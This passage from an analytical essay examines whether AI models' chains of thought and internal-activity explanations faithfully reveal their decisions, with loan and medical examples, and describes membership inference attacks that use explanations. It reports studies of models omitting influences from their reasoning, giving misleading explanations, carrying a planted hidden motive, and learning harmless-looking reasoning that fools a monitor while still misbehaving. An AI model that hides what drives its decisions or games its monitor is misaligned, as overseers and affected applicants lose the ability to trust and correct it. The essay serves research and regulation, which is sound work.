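3. They keep the question only if the model switches to C.
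4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose researchers ask 100 questions, the model switches to the suggested answer on 60, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those. The rate is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. In the other 45 switches, the reasoning gives only other grounds for the suggested answer. The 40 questions without a switch don't count, because there is no sign that the hint changed anything, so there is nothing to disclose. A few of the 60 switches may be accidents, since a model that wavers between two answers can switch without a hint.

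The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

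*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had followed the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did.

### Four different rates for one model

Two larger studies have since repeated the test on newer models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six hints. Over 41,832 runs, the models switched their answers 10,276 times. The share of those cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models did not consistently mention it more often.

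How often the hint was disclosed in the reasoning varied widely with the type of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that, without special instructions, they mentioned the hint only 20.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had very few trials. These figures include questions where the model ignored the hint, so they are not comparable with the 25% and 39%. Across the whole main experiment, models followed the hint 1,281 times and mentioned it in 899 (70%) of those cases. That figure is too favourable because in about a third of the trials the prompt included an instruction to look for hints.

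DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, in the one by Chen and colleagues, and in a 2025 study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite. Its four results are far apart:

| Study | Answers counted | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Those that switched to the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Those that switched to the hint | 59% |
| Young | Those that switched to the hint | 74.8% |
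| Mehta | All answers to questions with a hint | 32.3% |

Young suggests that his rate is higher than Chen's because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more statements as mentions, and the model may have changed between the two studies. A single percentage therefore depends on the test as much as on the model. If a bank reported that "our model discloses 75% of influences", the figure would come from tests with hints involving professors and answer keys, and an applicant would learn little from it about the influence of her postcode.

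### What counts as a mention

The result depends on the method of counting, even when the answers are the same. Young applied three methods to his 10,276 switched answers in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case alone, gave 69.7%.

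The gap was widest for the professor hint. The phrase search with the panel found a mention in 97.3% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. The search accepted any text in which a professor said or believed something, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor for its answer. A model can easily repeat the professor's opinion in its chain of thought and then argue for C as if it had reached that answer independently.

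The same problem would arise with a loan. Text that repeats the applicant's ethnicity from the form does not disclose that ethnicity affected the decision. In their study of loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues did not count such repetition as disclosure, but they did count a statement that a characteristic was "not a factor". That makes sense for their purpose, which was to find influences that the text does not mention. It would be dangerous as a legal standard, because a model could call ethnicity irrelevant, decide differently when the ethnicity changes, and still pass.

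### Telling the model to disclose everything

A bank might try to solve the problem with a better instruction, and Mehta tested two. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned hints from 20.7% to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling them to check the question for hints and report any they found raised it to 100%.

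The second instruction also led models to report hints that did not exist, which they did in 68.2% of trials in a separate experiment with no hints. In another experiment, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suspects that discussing the hint made it more prominent. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a model that lists influences whether or not they exist would not serve a loan applicant well.

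Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. He concludes that models detect the hints and deliberately leave them out. This goes further than the evidence, because the follow-up question itself suggests that there was a hint, and models that had readily reported hints in questions without any may simply be agreeing. Mehta acknowledges this possibility when he discusses the study's limits.

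### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test measures the wrong thing. A chain of thought has to leave out most of what a network computes, and one that leaves out the hint may still describe steps that produced the answer. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three types of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then tested those chains in other ways.

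One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the text as having mattered if the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 72% with a larger model. Another test altered the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single step of the reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the small models, at least half of the silent chains that the researchers could test contained a step that changed the answer when it was unlearned.

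Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch of k would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance reached almost 90% with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often lacks the space to do so.

This is the least convincing part of their case. If each chain has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

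1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A model that fails to mention the hint 87% of the time would therefore produce the same result. The researchers reply that two other types of hint, a tag in the question's code and a pattern of black squares, showed hardly any increase with larger batches in the small models, which they would not expect if mentions were random. But random mentions would also show hardly any increase if their rate were close to zero. In any case, a refused applicant receives one explanation, and the bank cannot know which of 16 to send her.

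Their best evidence comes from mixing questions and reasoning. The model receives the question with or without the hint, together with a chain of thought that it wrote for one version or the other. Invented numbers show how this works:

| Question | Chain of thought written for | Probability of answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | The question without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | The question without the hint | 30% |
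| Without the hint | The question with the hint | 35% |

Adding the hint to the question but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 20 points, which is the hint's direct effect. Keeping the original question but swapping in the new reasoning raises it by 25 points, which is the hint's indirect effect through the text. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer, even though it did not mention the professor.

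The study's automated judge found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, so some of the chains labeled "silent" did mention it. The researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the text false, but their result can be bad news for the person concerned. In the janitor's case, it would mean that his ethnicity led to the paragraph about his suspicious salary, and that this paragraph did lead to the refusal. Such an explanation would meet the condition of causal relevance but not that of completeness. Incompleteness is the fault that matters if the law requires a company to tell people which of their data the system used, as the CJEU held in CK's case.

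### Predicting how the model will decide the next case

Mayne and colleagues also object to the hint test because models should follow hints less often as they improve, which would leave fewer switched answers to examine. This has not happened everywhere yet, since the models in Young's study still followed hints in 20% to 45% of trials on average. But the objection is a good reason to have a test that does not depend on tricking the model.

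Their alternative measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer about a slightly different person, and it found the gains of 11% to 37% described earlier. In absolute terms, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions were the same when the chain of thought was used instead of the explanation written for the user. The benefit varied widely by subject, with explanations achieving 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

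GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation of its choice in a dilemma where driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to drive on again.

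The predictors got most of the benefit even when the explanation came from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, gaining between 28.0% and 33.2%. The model's own explanation added only 1.7 to 4.3 points, though it did so in all five model families. The rest of the benefit could come from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

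The researchers also found that, when models predicted people's incomes, changes to education and occupation made explanations more misleading than changes to sex, race or age did. This suggests that the models have difficulty describing complicated judgements and are not hiding a social bias. The result is reassuring, but it does not contradict the findings of Arcuschin and colleagues. An effect that changes a few decisions in every hundred hardly affects an average over thousands of predictions, so detecting it requires a test designed to find it.

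Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such effects and found them without planting a hint. Besides the effect of ethnicity, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Other models favoured female job applicants, or loan applications written in a formal tone, without citing gender or tone.

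These results also suggest that reasoning models may not fully solve the problem. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the special training, mentioned them only 7% of the time. But Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned influences in a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as in a conventional counterpart when they tested both on loan applications. Training may teach a model to mention a hint such as an odd sentence about a professor, but not to detect the effect of an applicant's religion.

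### How much research relies on the text

Barez and colleagues examined how many researchers treat the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. They had GPT-4o sort the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned the technique, by how much their claims depended on it. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning text were unfaithful. A typical example is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. Another 15.2% presented the text to people as an explanation but did not base a method or safety argument on it. The share of papers that relied on the text did not fall over the period.

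Reliance was more common than average in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, or 40%. In law and finance it was 3 of 13. The researchers checked these classifications by hand, but the groups are small, so the difference between medicine and the average is only rough. They describe a kind of medical system that takes a chest scan, estimates the likelihood of lung cancer and adds a rationale based on clinical guidelines. The rationale may be medically sound without explaining what the network responded to in the scan.

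Barez and colleagues argue that researchers and companies should not treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They want those who claim that the text makes a model interpretable to test its faithfulness with rigorous methods and report the results alongside the claim. They do not want to abolish the technique, since it helps people communicate with models and can reveal misbehaviour.

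They also accept that written reasoning may be more trustworthy on difficult tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results must be part of the computation. This argument is probably weaker for a typical loan application, because a model can weigh a dozen facts without writing anything down. The bank therefore cannot assume that the written steps were necessary.

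Requiring reasoning to look good could even lead models to hide misbehavior. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models during training for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but continued to misbehave. A bank that trained its model to write reasoning its lawyers approved of would risk the same result.

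### What a bank or hospital gets to see

Most of these studies examined the full reasoning text, which customers of the leading American companies usually do not receive. Anthropic told developers in July 2026 that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought". Its Claude models return either a summary of the reasoning or no reasoning text, and many return none by default. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview also returns none unless the developer asks for a summary.

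The policy used to be more open. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning. Customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact their account team, so a large bank might have been able to negotiate access.

OpenAI similarly shows users of models such as o3 and o4-mini only a summary of the reasoning, for safety, as its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains. It does make the raw text available for gpt-oss, a family of models that customers can run on their own computers. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this "for the time being".

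The full text a model writes can differ greatly from what the user reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched about 10,500 answers that had followed a hint, checking the reasoning and the final reply separately for relevant words. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reply in 0.5%. The large version of gpt-oss had such words in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in none of its 819 final replies. A word search is a crude measure, but finding no such words in any reply leaves little doubt that a user of that model would not have learned about the hint from the reply.

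This may also explain part of GPT-5.2's 2.0% rate in Mehta's study. OpenAI hosts that model, so an outside researcher cannot tell whether its hidden reasoning mentions hints more often.

A bank that uses a hosted model to assess loans could therefore keep the application, a summary of the model's reasoning and the final reply on file. The summary is itself an explanation produced afterwards, often by a separate model, and the bank can't compare it with the original reasoning. A data protection authority can't do so either, even if it orders the bank to hand over everything it has, because the bank never had the original. If the bank copies the summary into a notice to the applicant, it takes responsibility for reasons it couldn't check.

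If the bank ran an open model in-house, it could keep the full reasoning text, but it would also have to protect any private data the text repeats. The full text is better evidence than a summary, but on Young's figures it would still leave out between a tenth and three fifths of the hints that had changed an answer, depending on the model. The bank would learn more by resubmitting applications with one fact changed, and it could do this with a hosted model too.

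Young describes a stricter option for calculations, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. The steps in the program are then certain to be the ones that produced the result. A lender could use this method to apply a fixed scoring rule to a messy application. The guarantee does not cover the translation, so if the model misreads an applicant's income, the program will run correctly on the wrong figure. The method also does not work for questions that nobody can turn into a program, such as whether a patient's account of her symptoms is typical.

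A hospital is in a somewhat better position, because a doctor can use a chain of thought without knowing whether it is faithful. If the text recommends a drug because the patient's kidneys are healthy, the doctor can check the kidney results and the guideline. If they support the recommendation, she has a good reason to prescribe the drug, whatever happened inside the model. She still cannot tell from the text whether the model also relied on something the text left out, and the Pakistani trial shows how easily written advice containing errors can mislead trained doctors.

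### Whether people would pass the same test

People also give reasons after the fact. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant may sincerely believe she rejected him because of his income. The law accepts her explanation without examining her brain, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a model.

Barez and colleagues accept the comparison but give several reasons to hold models to a higher standard. Courts can cross-examine a person and compare her account with documents, while people often take a chain of thought at face value. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its reasoning separate from its real objectives. Courts can't freely inspect a person's thoughts, but researchers can inspect a model's internal computation, and they have already found cases in which a model described one method and used another.

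The point about training is the weakest of these, because employers also influence what their staff say, as the complaint about Earnest's incomplete drop-down menu illustrates. That case also shows that the reasons people give must meet a legal standard. Regulation B already requires accurate reasons whether a loan officer or a scoring model made the decision, but how well that requirement can be enforced differs between the two.

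Models are much easier to test than people. A loan officer who was given hundreds of applications a second time, with only the ethnicity changed, would probably notice. Arcuschin and colleagues ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4, and a bank could run it on its own model before any customer applies. Testing is also more important for a model, because its bias affects everyone who applies, not just one officer's applicants. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence about a model than about a person, even if the written reasons have to meet the same standard.

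The comparison with people is more persuasive where the law requires a justification. When a judge gives written reasons, a higher court asks whether they support the judgment in law and does not try to establish what the judge was thinking. A chain of thought can serve the same purpose if a responsible person checks the argument and adopts it as their own. But the decision to refuse the janitor could pass that kind of review even if his ethnicity was the deciding factor.

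## Tracing a computation inside a language model

Researchers at Anthropic found one of these mismatches when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the researchers had also traced the computation that produced the answer, and it followed a different method.

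*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents this trace and many others from the same model. Each is an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others as the model produced one output. Unlike a chain of thought, which is text the model generates to describe its reasoning, an attribution graph is built from measurements of the network.

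### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second set of components to imitate the parts of Haiku that process information at each word. This replacement has 30 million features, which here means patterns of activity inside the network. On average, about 235 of them are active at each word. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and many features stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

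The researchers then choose one prompt, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". For each pair of active features, they calculate

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Suppose the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the "Texas" feature, while a "state" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.2. "Texas" then receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Dallas" and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from "state", a total of 2.6. The influences add up because the researchers hold fixed the parts of the network that would make one influence depend on another. They therefore have no joint effects to divide, unlike a lender using Shapley values.

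Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links. A program removes the ones that contribute little to the output. Typically, a tenth of the features remain and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. The researchers then group the remaining features by meaning, largely by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

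The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers changed features inside Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using in effect a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

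Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku output 98. The estimate of the size remained, but the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The tests support the claim that there are two routes, but the graph doesn't predict every result.

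Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false self-report to the way models learn. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its ability to add developed separately, as training adjusted its weights, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

The example shows that a model can give a correct answer, describe a correct and standard method for reaching it, and still have used a different one. It does not show that the model lied, or that self-reports are usually wrong. Part of the reply fits the trace, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1. The explanation was also post hoc, because the researchers asked for it after the answer. In another of their examples, the reasoning came before the answer but was still unfaithful, because the model worked backwards from a target answer and made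 up an intermediate figure that would lead to it.

The difference hardly matters for a sum, because both methods give 95. It could matter a great deal for loan decisions, since two methods that give the same result for one applicant can give different results for the next.

### Two medical answers

A stated reason can also match the trace. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

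The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems that it had also represented as a possible diagnosis. The model had therefore used preeclampsia to reach its original answer. Unlike the written reason, the graph also showed that pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure.

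A second case, of a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, was less clear. Haiku recommended asking about chest pain and listed its reasons. The features for one of the relevant heart conditions received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses, as a good doctor would, so they could not use the graph to confirm or refute the reasons Haiku gave.

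These were textbook cases, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that such traces don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### What the graphs leave out

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Part of the loss comes from the replacement model. For Haiku, it had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the researchers add "error nodes" to the graph for whatever it failed to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement on its own chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded words that the original predicted easily, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

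With the errors added back, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt under study, but it may reach that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change inside both models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. For one prompt about Copenhagen, they saw signs of features for the city and for Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, a process their replacement model collapses into a single step.

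More is lost in making the graph readable. Ameisen and colleagues give a completeness score to each graph, which is roughly the share of the input to its important features that other visible features account for. They cut one graph down to four different sizes:

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A judge might be able to follow an explanation with 27 items, but it leaves more than 40% unaccounted for. These figures illustrate the conflict between concise and accurate explanations, which the CJEU left open in CK's case.

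The graphs also don't explain attention, which is how much each word draws on the others. They show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When the smaller model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acted mainly through attention. Ethnicity could have acted in the same way on the janitor's application, by making the model draw more heavily on the mismatch between his job and his salary. A graph might then show that the salary drove the refusal but not why it counted so much.

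The expert time required is a further obstacle. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, and testing can take longer. If a bank refused 1,000 applicants a month and wanted a graph for each, it would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of expert work a month before any testing. At the researchers' success rate, about 750 of those applicants would still have no useful explanation. Each graph also covers only one word, or piece of a word, in the output. If the model wrote 300 words of reasoning before the refusal, someone would have to choose which words to trace.

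Outsiders can now repeat the method on some models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for this research, reports that several groups have reproduced the method and that a free software library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. A bank's customers or regulator could not trace a Claude model this way, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

### Translating internal activity into text

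Reading an attribution graph takes training, so researchers have also looked for ways to turn a model's internal activity directly into words. One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented preliminary results for a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

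Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole sentences instead. They train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one word, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards a close match, on the theory that the second copy can succeed only if the description contains the right information. The score is

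1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score measures how well the numbers can be recovered from the description, but a description can score well without being true. The two copies might, for example, develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information does not seem to depend on the exact wording.

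*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a more worrying result from outside Anthropic. Before the main training, the translator normally learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing. The researchers had Claude supply false descriptions instead, and trained a translator for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a translator trained normally. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims about the text as accurate, compared with 7.6% for the normal translator.

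One likely reason is that both translators usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a description is true. The model was small and the training short, and Anthropic's translator for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text were accurate 64% of the time for the general theme, 28% for names and other entities, and 24% for details.

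These percentages cover only claims that a reader can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against known correct answers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for indirect confirmation. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translated text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's state. The poem then ended in a mouse rhyme about half the time.

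Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who could read the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The translator also writes hundreds of words or word pieces for every point it reads, so running it over all of a long conversation takes too much computation.

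### Why two research teams changed course

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025).

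Lindsey argues, in part, that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of models' internal activity. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

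A law that required banks to provide a complete account of a model's computation would demand something that two leading teams, with full access to their own models, no longer treat as their main goal. Their change of priorities does not prove that a complete account is impossible, especially since urgent safety work is one reason for the change.

### Testing for one sensitive attribute

A regulator could ask a much narrower question, such as whether an applicant's ethnicity influenced the refusal. The hypothesis to test then comes from the law. Lindsey and colleagues point out that forming a specific hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that simpler tools may be enough once someone has one.

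If the form states the applicant's ethnicity, the tester can change it and run the model again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. An internal test becomes useful when the form doesn't state the attribute and the model infers it from a name, an address or a turn of phrase, because a tester cannot easily remove all such clues without changing other facts that the lender may lawfully consider.

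Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an inference of this kind. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translated activity suggested that the model had identified the user as a non-native speaker. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the translated activity referred to that language well before the reply began and almost never to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne.

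A loan officer reading the English messages would not have noticed that the model had guessed the writer's first language. First language can indicate ethnic origin, and indirect clues to such a trait may count as special category data, so a lender may need to know about these guesses.

Finding the guess does not establish that it affected the decision. A model might represent an applicant as a woman, which these translators can reveal, and still ignore it when assessing the loan. To test for influence, an examiner could adapt the method from the preeclampsia case:

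1. Run many pairs of applications that differ only in the attribute, and find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes them.
2. Suppress that pattern while the model processes the real application, and record how the probability of refusal changes.
3. Suppress random patterns of the same strength, to see how much the probability moves when the change has nothing to do with the attribute.

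Suppose the model refuses an applicant with a probability of 62%. Suppressing the pattern for ethnicity lowers this to 41%, while suppressing each of twenty random patterns instead leaves it between 59% and 64%. That would be good evidence that something in the pattern counted against the applicant, though it might not be ethnicity alone, because features often combine several meanings. One of the "Texas" features in Haiku responds to law and government in Texas. A pattern for ethnicity might similarly include a neighbourhood or a style of writing, so the examiner would have to try it on other applications to see what else it affects.

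A negative result would be much weaker evidence. The examiner may have found only part of the pattern, or the attribute may have acted through a route that the test held fixed. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that when their method finds no problem in a safety audit, this should be only slightly reassuring. A regulator could treat a positive result as grounds for investigation, but should not let a bank use a negative one as proof that it did not discriminate.

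A bank that runs an open model could carry out this test itself, but one that rents a hosted model has no access to the model's internal activity. The rules would then have to require the provider to run the test, or the regulator would need the kind of access that the EU's AI Office can order for systems under its authority. The examiner would also need the exact version of the model that made the decision, which the provider may have since replaced.

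Even a convincing positive result does not explain why the model uses the attribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the unexpected replies in Russian and other languages probably came from training examples that paired a message translated into English with an untranslated reply.

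## Explanations that reveal the training data

Researchers explained Claude's unexpected replies in Russian by finding the training examples that probably caused them. If a hospital explained its own model this way, the examples would be patients' files. An explanation that doesn't mention the training data can also reveal which records a model learned from, because models tend to behave slightly differently on those records. More detail helps the person who asked for the explanation, but much of the privacy risk falls on other people whose records were used in training.

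### How an outsider can tell who was in the data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually has the record already, but learning that it was used for training can still harm the person. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of people with HIV, anyone who learns that a colleague's record was used also learns that the colleague has HIV. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) adds that such leaks make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR.

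*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first extensive study of whether explanations make it easier to tell if a record was in the training data. The attacker submits a record and receives the model's result with a feature attribution. Half of the submitted records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The attack uses a side effect of training. Training makes a model confident about the records it learns from, which tends to push the boundary between one result and another away from them. Around such a record the output is almost flat, so an attribution that measures slopes gives every input a small number. A new record is more likely to lie near the boundary, where the output changes steeply and the numbers are larger and more uneven. The attacker therefore calculates

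spread = Σ (φᵢ − average of all φ)²

where φᵢ is the number for input i, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the spread is below some cutoff. Attributions of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 have a spread of 0.02, while 2, −1 and −1 have a spread of 6. With a cutoff of 1, the attacker would guess that only the first record was in the training data.

| Data | Records | Facts per record | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack better than guessing? |
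|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 197,324 | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 67,330 | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| US patients with diabetes | 101,766 | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 14 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked where the model had partly memorised its training records and so did much worse on new ones. That is fairly reassuring for a short points table like SCHUFA's, which has little capacity to memorise individual records. But memorisation alone was not enough for the attack to work. It also failed on two image collections because the spread varied widely from image to image, even though one of the models classified 97% of its training images correctly and only 29% of new ones.

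An attacker who could also see the size of the model's error on each record learned nothing more from the attributions. Attributions help an attacker most when a service hides the model's confidence and shows only the result and the reasons, as in a refusal letter.

Attributions from LIME and SmoothGrad, which average over many altered copies of the input, gave this attacker no advantage over guessing. Shokri and his co-authors suspected that these methods protected privacy partly by being less faithful to the model. The altered copies often look unlike any real person's data, so the attributions may miss what the model does on real records. They argued that if a model has memorised a patient's data, an explanation of its result for that patient ought to reflect this.

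### What a counterfactual gives away

A counterfactual explanation shows how far an applicant's data are from a different result, and that distance is also a clue to whether the data were used to train the model. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) used this distance to build an attack. The attacker first requests explanations for a few dozen people already known to be in or out of the training data, perhaps from an earlier leak, and uses them to set a cutoff distance. After that, the attacker needs only one explanation per person. For one counterfactual method on the shopping data, the cutoff was 1.94, and the attacker inferred that anyone with a greater distance was in the training data.

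The table gives the share of correct guesses, with the best of three counterfactual methods. The last row comes from another team's experiments, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

| What the attacker uses | Queries per person | Shopping | Texas hospitals | Location data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's result is correct | 1 | 69% | 65% | 66% |
| A LIME explanation | 1 | 85% | 64% | 71% |
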